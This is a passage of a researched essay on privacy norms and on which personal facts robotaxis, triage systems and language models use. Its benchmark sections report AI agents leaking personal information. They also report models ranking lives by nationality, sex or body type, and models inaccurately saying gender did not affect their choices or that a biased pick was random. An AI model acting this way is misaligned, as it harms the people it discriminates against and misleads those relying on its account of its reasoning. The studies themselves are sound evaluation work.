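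The second stage is only a partial answer, since the company can also pay for better arguments there. But vagueness alone is not enough reason to reject the theory. European judges already decide whether indirect discrimination is proportionate, which also involves weighing unlike things. Diamantis offers no alternative and concedes that every other theory of privacy may be worse. A regulator could avoid many of the courtroom problems by applying the theory once, in advance, and publishing a list of what information phones may send to cars. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that American health privacy rules already specify who may receive which kinds of health information and what they may do with it.

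Many new information flows, such as those from a phone to a car, have no established norm. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that the first stage may then give no answer. In that case, Nissenbaum says, evaluators can map the five parameters and go straight to interests, values and purposes. Some researchers consider this inadequate for AI agents, which work across many settings at once and help shape the norms of those settings. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether to adapt the theory or discard it.

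Consent is not always necessary, which matters in emergencies because a car can't ask for it half a second before a crash. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may report infectious diseases to health officials against a patient's wishes, because stopping contagion is one of the purposes of healthcare. Rules for a crash can likewise be in place before it happens, as with the message to the ambulance crew.

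### Do AI agents respect these norms?

The sender at the third step could soon be an AI agent on Nora's phone that decides what to tell whom. Researchers have begun to test whether such agents keep information in its proper setting, mostly using office tasks and personal errands.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with apps such as a calendar, messages and shopping lists. Each task required the agent to share some items and leave out others. For example, an agent asked to send a colleague the list of office supplies might also send personal purchases from the same list. On average, agents leaked something in 67.9 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 percent, although both usually included what the task required. Among tasks that the agents attempted, three simple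 safeguards cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points. The safeguards also made the agents more useful.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with newer models, gave similar results. It covered 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks involving email, documents, travel bookings and other applications. Claude Opus 5 leaked least, in 32.5 percent of tasks with one kind of agent software and 43.6 percent with another. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9 or 45.0 percent, depending on the software, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4 percent. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, which is worrying for an agent that would face the same decision 110,000 times a year.

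Both teams selected tasks that had made other agents leak, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych advise reading their rates as rankings.

In the test by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked 17.1 percent of the credit card details they should have protected and 29.4 percent of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5 percent of booking details and 84.7 percent of personal preferences. They also broke health privacy rules less often than general ones. The agents seem to recognise facts that are sensitive in any setting, but do much worse with facts that are harmless in one setting and inappropriate to share in another. For example, they would probably protect Nora's diagnosis better than her travel plans.

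An agent's surroundings also affect how it handles information. *CI-Work* (2026) found that workplace agents did worse when they had retrieved a lot of surrounding material, and *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more willing to share sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so. If phones and cars negotiated with one another, a few indiscreet agents could make the rest more willing to share.

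Researchers dispute whether such tests measure contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine earlier studies of language models against four basic claims of the theory. Most described flows with all five parameters, but none used real social norms as the standard, relying instead on laws or survey answers. None went on to the second stage. The law may allow something that breaks a privacy norm, such as photographing a stranger on a train. Surveys record individual preferences, which may differ from what serves a setting's purposes, as when patients dislike the reporting of infectious diseases. The studies also didn't account for how a model's answer can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the options.

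The newer tests avoid some of these faults because they observe what agents do instead of relying on multiple-choice answers. But the main criticism still applies. Guo and colleagues took their norms from privacy laws and from a language model that played three people with different attitudes to privacy. They kept an item only if all three agreed that sharing it was wrong. This removes doubtful cases, including most of those in which a new flow of information might be justified, such as telling a car to leave Nora more room.

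Both tests also count only what an agent passes on to others. An agent that used information about Nora's heart to decide whom to help first, but told nobody about it, would get a perfect score.

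## How do better sensors and shared records widen the choice?

A system can weigh only the facts that reach it before it decides. A hospital may have hours or days to look things up. A robotaxi has a second or so after a pedestrian steps out, so any facts about her must come from its own sensors, a message, or records that somebody linked in advance. AI can also use the available facts to infer others that nobody collected.

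### What a car can find out

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, cameras show texture but judge distance poorly, while radar measures distance exactly but can't detect texture. A guess at someone's age or sex therefore depends mostly on the camera.

Research models have had mixed success at guessing pedestrians' sex and age from images. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) reports results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by missed cases and false alarms. On its pedestrian images, one model scored 0.96 for recognising women, 0.76 for under-16s and 0.69 for people aged 17 to 30. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) warns that errors can differ between groups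 when a model uses clothing, body shape or a blurred image, and advises against relying on these guesses alone for consequential decisions. Neither paper tested the software in a robotaxi.

Sensors inside cars are further along. For about twenty years, new American cars have had to protect small children from the front passenger airbag, and many do it with a seat sensor that switches the airbag off. Since July 2026, every new car in the EU must warn distracted drivers, usually with a camera that tracks their eyes. EU law requires the system to delete its data immediately and forbids sharing it. Without that rule, a hospital could learn from the camera that Daniel, the injured driver in the earlier example, had been looking at his phone.

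Some cars also broadcast messages to one another. Under the main American standard, they send their position, speed, direction and size about ten times a second, but nothing about the people on board. The same standard defines a message for pedestrians' phones, with optional fields for slow movement and for impaired vision, hearing, mobility or cognition. Few phones send this message, but a car that can read it could receive information about a disability that cameras can't detect.

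Medical records reach ambulances and hospitals much more easily than they reach cars. Many phones can send emergency services a stored list of conditions and allergies during a call, and American emergency doctors can often open records from other hospitals. No robotaxi company is known to look up pedestrians' diagnoses.

### Race in an X-ray

A hospital's AI can detect a patient's race from medical images even if nobody recorded it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

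AI models recognised patients' race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, from chest CT scans with 0.87 to 0.96 and from mammograms with 0.81. They also worked on images from other hospitals. Radiologists had widely assumed that race could not be recognised from such images. The researchers couldn't determine which image features revealed it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. The models even recognised race in images so heavily filtered that no anatomy was visible.

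Heart ultrasound gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately from the videos, but predicted race less accurately. The race predictions also transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on other differences between the groups of patients.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images. The model had not been trained to identify demographics, but a simple classifier could recover them from its internal data, with an AUC of 0.92 for women and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists identified race only slightly better than chance. The model misclassified women, younger patients and Black patients as healthy more often than other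 patients.

A model's ability to detect race does not prove that it used race to make those mistakes, and deleting the signal for race may not make it fair. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) subtracted that signal from what six models had extracted from each image, and the AUC for findings such as pneumonia fell by only 0.0015. Subtracting the signal for heart failure, which the models encoded less strongly, lowered it by 0.018. Accuracy differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the gap. However, the subtraction removed only the simplest form of the signal, and a more flexible model could still recover race afterwards.

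Race can also affect a triage score through a faulty instrument. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model using heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.74. The most informative input was the reading from the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the finger. When the researchers instead used oxygen levels measured through a line in an artery, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Oximeters tend to read too high on dark skin, so a triage score that uses their readings can underestimate how ill a Black patient is, even if race is not one of its inputs.

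### Age and sex in a way of writing

Text also reveals a lot about people. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), language models inferred facts such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. Their first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 chats. Its first guesses were right for 80 percent of demographic and socioeconomic facts and 75 percent of mental health facts. The chats were synthetic, and their disclosures differed from those in real counselling sessions.

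For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, sex or similar facts, then asked a model to infer those facts from the rest. The model scored an F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the signal for country and gender was in the first 5 percent of a history.

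The model mistook half of the women for men, partly because it associated technical questions with men. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A triage chatbot that guessed age this way would be wrong about the patients for whom age matters most, and might treat a 60-year-old's chest pain as a young person's.

A guess does no harm until it changes a decision. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) looked for such changes. They added the same new question, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They then compared the answers of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, across groups of users. A doctor had checked that the right answer to the medical questions didn't depend on who was asking.

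Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on a little under half of the 102 medical questions. Both models told users from most non-white groups to seek care more often than they told white users, but told users of mixed ethnicity to do so less often. They were also less likely to send older people to a doctor for the same symptoms. Women were less likely than men to hear that they qualified for a government benefit, although eligibility did not depend on gender.

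The study's design makes these rates higher than they would be in ordinary use. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues chose the ones on which each model was least certain, where a small difference in the prompt can change the answer. The conversations also differed in content, not just style, and some users may have stated their age or ethnicity. So the study can't show that wording alone caused the changes. But it suggests that counterfactual audits can miss something if they edit only a label such as "woman" or "aged 75", because a patient's own messages can reveal the same information after the label is removed.

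### Records made for another purpose

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors and its OnStar service of collecting drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and late-night driving, and selling the data without proper consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices. An order that became final in January 2026 bars GM from giving such data to those agencies for five years, but still allows it to send a car's location to emergency services.

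Texas had sued GM in August 2024. In January 2025 it also sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that Allstate paid app developers to include software that tracked more than 45 million Americans through their phones. A planner or a triage score could use data like these as a ready-made but poor measure of fault, since a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child looks much like one who brakes hard after following too closely.

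The US government has been linking its records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove "information silos" and share unclassified data. In April the tax agency agreed to help immigration officials find people's addresses, and in June the health department gave them data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Several states sued. In August a federal judge blocked the use of their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, then in December allowed officials to use basic details such as addresses.

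None of these links was built to decide whom to rescue, but one that carries a patient's address could later carry income or immigration status to an agency that rations help. Such links may also keep people away from clinics, which leaves them with less complete medical records when they next need a hospital bed.

### Limits on obtaining the fact

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses this problem in two ways. Its purpose limitation rule bars organisations from reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the reason they collected it. The European Court of Justice has also extended the regulation's restrictions on special categories of data, such as health and ethnicity, to data from which someone could infer such facts. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that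 the data in an online order for pharmacy medicines count as health data, even if the customer may be buying the medicines for someone else.

On that reasoning, a company that infers heart disease from step counts is handling health data. Ordinary observation is less likely to count. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not automatically special-category data, but it becomes so if the operator processes it to deduce something about health. A car can therefore register a wheelchair to predict the wheelchair's movement.

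The GDPR also permits the use of health data to protect someone's life when the person can't consent, such as when a patient is unconscious. A robotaxi company would struggle to rely on this exception. A crash may leave no time to ask pedestrians for consent, but the company would have had to connect their health records to its cars months earlier, when it could have asked.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, sex, health and disability are not on the list, so the ban doesn't stop a camera from estimating a pedestrian's age. It also doesn't clearly cover an X-ray model that could reveal race but never labels anyone by race.

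In the United States, the law varies by state. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before it scans the geometry of someone's face, which no car can obtain from a passer-by. A car can detect that a person is crossing the road without such a scan. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, and generally requires consent unless the data are necessary for a service the person requested. That exception doesn't cover a pedestrian, who hasn't requested any service from a passing robotaxi. If the company can't link the inference to an identifiable person, it could still argue that the Act doesn't apply.

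### Is it negligent not to look?

Accident law can have the opposite effect. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by US crash investigators at the NTSB, reports that she had run out between stopped vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its own modelling showed an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026)).

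The road safety regulator NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough given the school and "the presence of young pedestrians". This implies that a car should notice children and slow down before one of them runs out. The German traffic rule published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz is stricter, because it requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help.

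Negligence cases support a duty to notice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most owners didn't supply them. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workers guarded a trench in a way that warned only people who could see. A blind man fell and lost his hearing, and Britain's highest court held that the workers should have expected blind pedestrians. *Paris v Stepney* (1951) concerned a mechanic whose employer knew he had only one good eye. The employer should have given him goggles, even if it didn't owe them to workers with two good eyes, because an injury to his good eye could blind him.

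In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand said that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the severity of that harm. Probability and severity are also the first two factors in a planner's formula. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph over 100 metres delays a passenger by between five and six seconds, so ignoring a crowd of schoolchildren would be hard to justify if the car could recognise them cheaply.

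In all these cases, though, the precaution protected the vulnerable person without endangering anyone else. Putting a radio on one tug, for example, doesn't endanger another. But if a car uses age to decide which of two pedestrians to hit, protecting one endangers the other, whose family can also sue. The cases are therefore good authority for braking early near an old or disabled person, but weak authority for steering toward someone sturdier. German law may require the early braking and forbid steering toward the sturdier person.

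Hospitals also have to use some available facts but not others. A doctor who gives penicillin without opening a record that lists an allergy to it has probably been negligent. But a German court would probably not find a hospital negligent for failing to rank intensive-care patients by how long they are likely to live afterwards, however accurate and easy to obtain that estimate was. The German statute that forbade such ranking is void, but the Federal Constitutional Court warned in its 2021 order that it would regularly put last the people whose disability shortens their lives.

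This gives carmakers an incentive to remove a useful safety feature. A car that recognises age so that it can brake earlier for old people also has that information when braking fails. Its developers can withhold it from the part of the software that chooses between people, but a jury may then see from the log that the car had identified a pedestrian as 75 and that the software didn't use this information. A company could avoid creating that evidence by removing age recognition altogether, but its cars would then lose the ability to brake earlier for old people in everyday driving. Regulators could reduce this incentive by stating in advance which part of the software may use age and for what.

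### Does knowing more make a system fairer?

In *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness*, Di Bello and Gong (2023) give a moral argument against choosing to remain ignorant. They compare a doctor who diagnoses from a few symptoms with one who considers all of them. The second doctor is more conscientious, and they think algorithms owe people the same care.

They tested the idea on a simulated population of two groups. Each person had 20 attributes, 8 of which were distributed differently in the two groups, and the attributes together determined whether an outcome such as an illness occurred. They then gave a statistical model more and more of the attributes and measured two kinds of fairness:

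- Predictive parity means that the model's predictions are right equally often in both groups. If it says that 100 people in each group will fall ill, about the same number in each do.
- Classification parity means that the model makes equal errors about people who are in fact alike. It misses the same share of ill people in each group and raises false alarms about the same share of healthy ones.

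When groups have different rates of illness, a model that makes mistakes generally can't achieve both predictive parity and classification parity. In the simulation, adding attributes improved accuracy and predictive parity. Classification parity rose and fell erratically, and was perfect only when the model had no information or complete information. Di Bello and Gong conclude that classification parity deserves little weight. Their conclusion is easier to accept for a loan than for a pedestrian detector, where a higher miss rate for one group means its members get hit more often.

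In one of their results, a model given none of the attributes linked to group membership missed more of the cases in the group where the outcome was more common. If the outcome is a serious illness, leaving those attributes out harms the sicker group.

Richer information can also make a protected attribute unnecessary. Di Bello and Gong describe a model that assigns everyone their group's average risk, 70 percent in one group and 40 percent in another. Its scores are correct on average, but it treats people carelessly by ignoring everything else about them. A planner that assumes every 75-year-old is equally frail does something similar. Measuring each person's bones or heart would be fairer in this respect, but it would require the medical facts that privacy law and contextual integrity keep away from cars. The argument for knowing more is much stronger in an intensive-care unit, which already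 has those facts.

Di Bello and Gong note that the more attributes a model uses, the fewer people share any one combination, so its estimates become less reliable unless the data set grows. Irrelevant attributes did not improve accuracy in their simulation, and collecting them costs money and reduces privacy. Their measures concern only predictions, not value weights.

### People the system can't read

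The simulation gave the model the same attributes for everyone, which real sensors and records won't do. Suppose a robotaxi must swerve left, with a 10 percent chance of hitting Nora, or right, with a 12 percent chance of hitting Omar. Both have weak hearts and a 30 percent chance of dying if hit. Nora's phone reports her condition, and Omar has no smartphone. For anyone whose health it doesn't know, the car assumes a 20 percent chance of death. (The numbers are invented.)

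| What the car knows | Left (Nora) | Right (Omar) | Car goes | Deaths per 1,000 such emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024 | left | 30 |
| Nora's only | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024 | right | 36 |
| Both | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.036 | left | 30 |

An accurate fact about Nora makes the result worse because the car has no comparable fact about Omar. Assessing one person more carefully than the other would count against the car under Di Bello and Gong's principle of "equal conscientiousness." A simple remedy is to use a type of fact only when the system has it for everyone in the choice.

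The drawback of that remedy is that, if 20 percent is the right average for people without a signal, using Nora's diagnosis saves lives over many emergencies, even though people like Omar lose. But the average may well be wrong, because people without smartphones are often older. The developers could estimate a separate, higher risk for people who send no signal, but they would then be using the missing phone as a proxy for age.

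Hospital scores have the same weakness. A patient who has rarely seen a doctor has few recorded diagnoses, so a model can score them as healthier than they are. Data about a person can also count against them. If Nora's phone had reported an unusually strong heart, that would have been a reason to steer the car toward her.

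## Which facts do language models weigh now?

Researchers have to test a language model to find out which facts about people affect its choices, because nobody writes down its value weights. The model learns from huge amounts of text and from later training on which answers people prefer, whereas the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues uses a formula that anyone can read.

Researchers mostly use two methods to find out which facts about people language models weigh. In a forced choice, the model has to pick between lives, for example between saving people from one country or from another, and researchers look for a pattern across thousands of answers. In a counterfactual audit, they change a fact about the person in a realistic case, such as a triage note, and check whether the model's answer changes. Forced choices can reveal a ranking of people that contradicts the model's answers to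 direct questions about it, but users rarely ask a model to make such choices. Audits are closer to how a hospital would use a model, though they detect only the effects of facts that the researchers thought to change.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer A or B. They asked each question in both orders, then gave every outcome a utility, a score that predicts how often the model prefers it to another outcome:

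probability of preferring x to y = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score varies between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average, the model should prefer each one 50 percent of the time. If the gap between their averages equals their combined spread, it should prefer the one with the higher average 84 percent of the time.

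To compare countries, they varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that have the same utility as one life from another. GPT-4o's rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives.

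An exchange rate of ten to one is hard to compare with a value weight of 0.1, because on this curve a high rate can come from either a strong preference for one country or low sensitivity to the number of people saved. If both countries have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power of (the difference in b ÷ a). If b differs by 1, the rate is about 2.7 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.43. The preference between the countries is equally strong in both cases, but the second model is less sensitive to the number of people saved.

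### One target out of four

White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) covers many more attributes, including religion, body type and phone brand. It ran 15 models through 20 scenarios in six languages, more than 1.35 million times in all. Each scenario describes four people who differ in only one attribute. In some scenarios the model chooses whom to attack, and in others whom to rescue. It "must select exactly one target", so it can refuse only by disobeying. A model that obeyed without bias would pick each person about 25 percent of the time.

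All 15 models departed from the fair rate. Grok 4.1 targeted obese people at 3.9 times that rate, or nearly every time in a group of four. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often targeted people without a phone, at 2.9 and 3.3 times the fair rate. Among nationalities, Grok targeted Chinese people most, while Mistral's model targeted Americans, Russians and Germans most.

These effects look enormous partly because nothing else distinguishes the four people. A model that valued one of them 0.1 percent less than each of the others could target that person every time. The benchmark shows whom a model favors and how consistently, but not how many other lives the model would give up to follow that preference.

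How often the models refused depended on the answer format. White Circle ran each test once with answers in ordinary text and once with answers in a fixed data format that software can read.

| Share of requests refused | Rescue, ordinary text | Rescue, fixed format | Military, ordinary text | Military, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
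| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 33% | 1% | 66% |

Kimi refused more often in the fixed format, but most of the other models refused less often. This matters for hospitals because a program that passes a model's answer to a bed-management system usually needs a fixed format. A tester who typed the same question into a chat window might see Claude Opus 4.5 refuse and conclude that it never ranks people for rescue. White Circle also found larger biases in the fixed format. Some models described their choice as random but picked the same religion or nationality at least 40 percent of the time.

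### Women and men

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered every version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. The other seven models each accepted harm to a man more readily than harm to a woman in at least one version. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.2 for torturing a woman and 5.4 for torturing a man, whereas Claude Fable 5 averaged 5.0 and 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered 7 in three of the versions but averaged 1.5 for abusing a woman.

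Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman. Fable refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman. The averages exclude refusals, so they probably understate how differently these two models treat the sexes.

A milder test found smaller effects. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models everyday conflicts at work, at home, in education and in public life. Each conflict had two possible decisions, which the researchers presented in both orders. Swapping the genders of the two people involved changed the model's decision in 8.1 percent of cases. In 69 to 99 percent of the changed cases, depending on the model, the model backed whichever proposal came from the woman. When asked whether gender had influenced their decisions, the models often answered no for decisions that the swap had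 changed.

Results for one model are a poor guide to how another will behave. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) ran 50,400 trials with nine models and found that open models leaned more toward marginalised groups, while closed models tended to favour mainstream groups.

### Do forced answers reflect stable values?

The main objection to forced choices is that the question creates the preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparison on GPT-4o with different answer options. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

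Mazeika and colleagues expected something like this, noting that a model may deny favouring a country when asked directly. The two results are compatible. GPT-4o treats lives as equal when the prompt allows that answer, and chooses on some other basis when it doesn't. Which result matters for a hospital depends on how it words its prompt. GPT-4o has to choose between patients if asked "Which patient gets the bed?", but not if the prompt also offers a lottery.

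Small changes in wording can matter as much. An earlier study suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several in the trolley problem. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reworded the question, and GPT-4o then chose to save the larger number 99 to 100 percent of the time, like the reasoning models.

Models' answers about lives, however, are more consistent than their answers on most other subjects. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions, from least to most desirable, of each of 100 statements like those Mazeika and colleagues had used. They had models compare every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of the comparisons passed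 this test. For statements about life and species, the figure was 68 percent without step-by-step reasoning and 89 percent with it, compared with 40 and 43 percent for religion. But a model can consistently prefer more of one good thing to less and still rank nationalities differently from one day to the next.

A language model with stable preferences may still have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) collected models' choices about Moral Machine characters, among other things, while varying the order, wording and labels of the options. Several hidden orderings predicted the choices better than one did, so a single list of value weights would not describe such a model well.

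Models also don't always act on their stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated how models ranked outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a particular country. It then made those outcomes the reward for succeeding at an unrelated task, and found a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. A ranking from forced choices is therefore a good reason to test a hospital's model for the same bias, but it should not replace that test.

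### Audits of emergency care and pain treatment

In the largest clinical audit, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got recommendations for mental health assessment six to seven times as often as others. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

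Some of these differences help the patient, such as being sent to urgent care when beds are short, and others do harm, such as an unnecessary invasive procedure. An audit therefore has to report whether a change helps or harms the patient, as well as how often it occurs.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, an audit of children's triage published in October 2026, used 352 real emergency visits. It counted how often adding a phrase about a fact such as race or language moved a child to a different urgency level, even though the prompt had told the model to ignore such facts. GPT-OSS-120B changed the urgency level after 53 percent of the phrases about race or language, and one version of MedGemma, a medical model, did so after 72 percent.

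Those figures exaggerate the role of race and language because the comparison case had no added phrase. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding "Black" changed 19.0 percent of answers and adding "White" changed 15.9 percent, so most of the instability came from adding any phrase. Language had a clearer effect, as the same model raised the urgency of 17.1 percent of cases when the child needed an interpreter and 4.8 percent when the child spoke English.

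Further training on triage cases, most with urgency levels assigned by nurses, made Qwen much more stable. Phrases about race then changed fewer than 5 percent of its answers, and it still raised the urgency of every case when the researchers added a seizure. But a model trained on nurses' ratings may also learn their biases. If nurses had underestimated the urgency of some cases in which the notes revealed the child's background in other ways, adding a phrase about race would not expose that bias.

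Pain treatment is a good place to look for racial bias because American doctors have long undertreated the pain of Black patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (November 2026) found almost none in current models. They gave four open models six cases in their first study. In their second, they gave 17 models the same six cases plus 50 written by a clinician. They varied race and sex, which were either stated or implied by the patient's name, and compared each patient with a white man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

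A null result is informative only if the study could have detected a real difference. In 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings on the clinician's cases, Young and Matthews could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, because the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended them.

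They also measured how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again. Without that figure, an audit can mistake random variation for bias. In one study they review, a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7 percent of repeated runs. If an audit of that agent found that 9 percent of its answers changed with the patient's sex, this would be very little evidence of bias. An earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews found changes of 9.9 to 43.8 percent when they switched the patient's gender, and the upper end of that range is much harder to explain as random variation.

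The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race did. The share of answers recommending the higher dose for the same white man ranged from 6 to 93 percent, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital using a model that rarely recommends the higher dose could undertreat pain in patients of every race without breaking any discrimination law.

The clinical results are mixed, and the facts that seem to matter most are not always those the law protects most strongly. Young and Matthews describe another triage audit, which compared the models' rankings with what later happened to patients. It found harmful changes linked to psychiatric history, homelessness and drug use, but not to race, language or insurance.

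### When the label disappears

Most audits state a patient's identity outright, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". Developers train models to be careful around such words, so these audits may measure how models react to the label. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, June 2026) tested whether the same models behave differently when they have to infer a person's identity.

The study used 100 everyday dilemmas with two options, one of which was better for a particular person. Each of 14 models first answered with no information about that person's identity. It then answered again with a prompt that introduced four people and told it to assume that one of them was the person in the dilemma. In one version, the prompt listed each person's gender and race. In the other, the model had to deduce them from a logic puzzle with clues such as "A and B have the same gender."

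A decision counted as harmful if learning the person's identity made the model switch away from the option that helped that person. This happened in about 10 percent of possible cases when the prompt stated the identity and about 15 percent when the model had to solve the hard version of the puzzle to learn it, an increase of 4.4 percentage points. Changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The averages cover 13 models because the fourteenth gave too few usable answers. The models nearly always solved the puzzle, so mistakes about identity can't explain the increase.

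By contrast, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B treated people somewhat better when the label was hidden. GPT-4o's treatment of women improved most. Its harmful changes for women exceeded favourable ones by 1.1 points with labels, but favourable changes exceeded harmful ones by 6.8 points with the puzzle. Hiding the label also changed where other models ranked. Grok 4.1 looked among the fairest with labels, but its rate of harmful decisions about women was 5.5 points higher with the puzzle.

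Solving a puzzle also requires extra reasoning, which could make a model's answers worse for reasons unrelated to identity. Shafiei and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that contained no demographic facts. In the smaller open models, the extra reasoning explained most of the effect. In the most advanced models, hiding the label mattered more, but the overall effect was smaller.

Every group did worse on balance when the labels were removed, including men and white people, so much of the 4.4-point average does not reflect differences between groups. Discrimination law is concerned with those differences. When harmful changes are subtracted from favourable ones, white people were 2.9 points ahead of Hispanic people with labels and 5.0 points ahead without them. An audit that used only labels would have missed that increase.

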